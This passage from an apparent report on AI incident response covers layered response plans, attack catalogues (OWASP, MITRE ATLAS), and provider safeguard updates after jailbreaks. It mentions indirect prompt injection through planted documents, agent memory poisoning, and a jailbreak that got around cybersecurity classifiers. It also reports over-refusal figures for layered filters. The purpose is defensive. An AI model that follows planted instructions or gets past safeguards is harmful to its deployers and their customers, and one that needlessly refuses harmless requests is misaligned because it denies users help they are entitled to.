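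Specialists increasingly favour this approach. OWASP, an open community of security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommended controls that start by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" (OWASP, 2026). The 2026 edition moved "excessive agency", meaning that a system has more access or independence than its task needs, from sixth place to third. Incident data and a vote among practitioners both supported the move. This is decent evidence about where the damage happens, but it doesn't measure how much damage effect-based triggers prevent. Several of the people who praise the approach also work for companies that sell such controls.

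### A plan in layers

Rules like these need frequent adjustment, but a company can't ask its owner to approve a new threshold every morning. It can avoid this by dividing its documents according to how fast they age:

| Layer | Contents | When it changes | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Scope, authority to stop systems, severity levels, duties to notify | Rarely, after a scheduled review or a major change in the business | The owner or board, after legal advice |
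| Playbooks | Steps for each type of incident | After each incident or exercise | The incident commander and the system's owner |
| Detection rules | Templates, thresholds, lists of permitted recipients | On any day | The engineer on call, with a colleague's check |

Telephone numbers belong in an appendix that the IT manager can correct without asking anyone.

A review after an incident should decide which layer to change. The coalition wants reviewers to establish whether the attack technique was known or new, and to give each resulting task an owner and a deadline. If the planted text was new but the e-mail check held it, the engineer might add a template and leave the playbook alone. If the clerks followed the playbook and the leak continued, the playbook needs revision. If everyone knew what to do but nobody had permission to do it, the plan needs revision. Brennen lists nine topics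 that every AI incident policy should settle, including who will revise policies and procedures.

The plan also has to limit what the lower layers can do. At the shop, a detection rule might be allowed to hold a message or alert somebody, but adding a rule that can switch off the whole assistant would count as a playbook change. One engineer could tighten a rule alone at night, but loosening it would need a second person, for the same reason that a restart needs more approval than a pause.

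Frequent changes make mistakes more likely. If the engineer makes 250 changes a year and each has a 1% chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one breakage that year is about 92% (1 − 0.99^250). If tests catch four out of five faulty changes, the chance falls to about 39%. The tests can be as simple as running the new rule over last week's ordinary messages, then over the saved evidence from old incidents. The engineer can also keep the previous version ready to restore.

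A more realistic test is shadow deployment, in which a new filter examines live traffic but doesn't block anything. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to measure how often Anthropic's new safeguards would refuse requests. The shop could do the same for a day and count the replies that its new rule would have held. In an emergency, the shop would have to skip this step, so an emergency rule should expire after a few days unless somebody renews it.

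Staff also get tired of revisions. Layers help because the clerks never have to read the detection rules. They need retraining only when a playbook changes what they do, and most new wordings won't require that.

### How catalogues reach a responder

The engineer has to hear about new types of attack from somewhere. The two best-known public sources are MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's lists. MITRE also runs ATT&CK, an older and larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, which gives a useful comparison:

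| Catalogue | Updates in 2025 | Updates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | March, April, August, September, October, November | At least February and April; a monthly schedule announced by May |
| OWASP's list for language-model applications | None | August |
| MITRE ATT&CK | April, October | April, October |

The ATLAS dates up to October 2025 come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and those for November and February come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced the monthly schedule in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. Updates have become much more frequent since 2024, when there were three. ATLAS also grew from 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025 to 140 that November.

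OWASP updates its list more slowly. The "2025" edition came out on 17 November 2024, according to TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025), and the next followed on 3 August 2026, more than 20 months later. OWASP also released a separate list for agents in December 2025. The slower pace suits a list of ten broad risks. Prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information stayed in the top two places, so a manager who used the old edition in July 2026 would not have been badly misled.

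A newly described attack goes through several steps before it can show up in a company's alerts. In March 2025, for example, researchers described an attack that plants false records in an agent's memory. MITRE added a technique for poisoning an agent's memory to its ATLAS catalogue in September, six months later. MITRE also publishes the catalogue as data files that security software can import, but an entry describes a technique and may suggest ways to reduce the risk. Someone still has to turn it into a detection rule that fits the company's own system before an analyst can see an alert labelled with the technique's code.

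Many companies colour in a chart of the attack techniques for which they have a detection rule, and wrongly treat the coloured squares as protection. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) examined 144 detection rules for Windows, and CTID's *Blog Posts* report that matching rules to ATT&CK entries doesn't show how deep or how good the detection is. The same is probably true of ATLAS. A rule that recognises only one planted document would colour the square for indirect prompt injection just as a database limit would.

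MITRE has tried to speed up this process by starting rapid reports on new incidents. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* matches incidents involving an AI agent called OpenClaw to techniques and countermeasures. Cunningham and Dotter also describe scripts that imitate attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. MITRE planned to release the code publicly. A company could use such scripts to test whether a coloured square reflects a working defence.

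The shop has nobody to import data files, but its IT manager could spend half an hour a month reviewing the new ATLAS entries. MITRE grades each technique as feasible (it worked in research), demonstrated (it worked in a realistic test) or realized (an attacker has used it). The manager could start with the realized techniques and check whether an existing rule would detect the effect of each one. Most months, the existing rules will be enough and nothing will need to change.

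Updates to a catalogue also create work for its users. In April 2026 MITRE split one of ATT&CK's main categories, "defense evasion", into two, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) points users to guidance on making the change. OWASP reuses its numbers between editions, which can mislead anyone searching old incident records. "LLM03" meant supply-chain risk in the 2025 edition and means excessive agency in the 2026 one, so a record should always include the edition's year.

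The 2026 edition is also OWASP's first to use incident data. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The practitioners' vote received three-quarters of the weight and the data one-quarter. On the data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to good defences, and Invicti, a security company, concludes that "the defenses are working". That may be partly true, but vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in named products. A planted document that deceives one shop's assistant would rarely get an entry, so the low count may be a poor measure of how often prompt injection happens.

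By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, even though it was near the top in the data. This matters because effect-based triggers can miss misinformation, as the shop's e-mail rule does when the system gives a confident wrong answer about returns.

### Updating safeguards after a jailbreak

A company can't retrain a model it rents, so for some attacks it has to wait for the provider. *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper, describes a method that developers can use once they have seen a new jailbreak. A language model writes many variants of one successful example, and engineers train a filter on them. In the paper's tests, attacks got past the best filter 12% of the time without the variants and about 1.3% of the time with the largest number the researchers tried. The gain makes sense, since an attacker whose text no longer works will try rewording it.

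Anthropic has published most of the recent figures that also bear on harmless requests:

| Update | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| New classifiers, January 2026 | In 1,700 hours of testing, no single jailbreak got detailed answers to all eight target questions | 0.05% of live traffic flagged in all, against 0.38% for the earlier system |
| Fable 5, cybersecurity, June 2026 | The reported technique fails in over 99% of cases | More coding requests blocked; no figure |
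| Fable 5, biology, August 2026 | Still generally blocks harmful questions; no figure | About 85% fewer biology questions diverted to a weaker model |

Cunningham and colleagues built the January system to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The first classifier can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing. At a million exchanges a day, the new rate means 500 refusals instead of 3,800. The testing result is less conclusive than it seems, because experts outside the paid testing programme had completely broken an intermediate version, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

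Anthropic made the June update in an emergency. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5, which had been out for three days. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new classifier, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

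Those 18 days include the government's review, so they are a poor measure of how fast a developer can repair a safeguard. But they do show the disruption customers may face. A company that had built its assistant on Fable 5 lost access to the model without warning because of a weakness unrelated to customer service.

The danger may also have been small, since Anthropic found that all eight other models it named, some much weaker, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks they unlock, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique. This jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and is setting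 up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

The biology update, by contrast, narrowed what was blocked. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining. Blocking broadly first and narrowing later is sensible when the possible harm is catastrophic. But a pharmacy's chatbot running on Fable 5 would have given a weaker model's answers to many ordinary questions until August.

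Such diversions can confuse an investigation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't easily tell which model had answered them, and that on one programming test Fable 5 diverted every task. A deployer should therefore log both the model it requested and, if the provider reveals it, the model that replied.

False-refusal rates can be compared only when they are measured on similar requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defences on 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones. The model refused 8% of the harmless prompts without any defence. Adding either of two common kinds of detector left 26% unanswered. An instruction that primed the model to refuse left 39% unanswered and stopped no attacks. These rates are hundreds of times higher than Anthropic's 0.05%, largely because most live requests have nothing to do with dangerous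 subjects. Two detectors that each block 26% of prompts could together block anywhere from 26% to 52%, depending on how often they block the same ones. A provider that adds a layer after every jailbreak can therefore make its model steadily less useful.

A classifier for weapons questions does not protect the shop against planted product sheets. OpenAI retrains its browser agent against prompt injection and can include attacks seen in real use, but a customer can't speed this up. OpenAI advises users to limit the accounts that an agent is logged in to, check its requests for confirmation carefully and give it narrow tasks. These measures all limit what an attack can do, and they work before the update arrives. After each change by the provider, the shop can also rerun its 200 ordinary questions and its saved product sheet to see whether the assistant has become easier to fool or refuses more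 customers.

### Rehearsing an attack that nobody has named

An exercise shows whether people can use the plan when no playbook fits. In one scenario from In-Q-Tel's hour-long tabletop exercise, "When AI goes HAIWIRE", a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The players have no attacker to block, and they have to decide what to do with a system they no longer trust long before anyone could explain the fault.

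In the shop's version of the exercise, the person running it picks an attack that is missing from the playbooks and tells the players only what they would see, such as eleven customers complaining that refunds went to the wrong account. If the players spend the hour arguing over which playbook applies, the playbooks probably depend too much on knowing the cause.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly exercises. If five people spend an hour on each, that takes 20 working hours a year, plus preparation. A twelve-person business might hold one full exercise a year and run a ten-minute test of the off switch in each of the other three quarters. Larger exercises, such as the two that the JCDC ran in 2024, test cooperation between organisations and can't replace a business's own exercises.

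There is less evidence that exercises make responses faster. Brennen presents In-Q-Tel's as a way to show why preparation matters, but gives no before-and-after response times. Incident response planning more broadly has some expert support. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank work on AI security. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. The ranking reflects opinion, and the paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

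A company can measure its own response times by having someone record, in each exercise, when the alert arrives, when the right person answers, when that person decides and when a test confirms that the assistant has stopped. The scenario should change each time, because a team that improves from 40 minutes to 12 on the same scenario may only have memorised it. An unannounced drill at night gives a more realistic time than a meeting scheduled weeks ahead. Four results a year are too few to prove much, but they will show which step takes longest.
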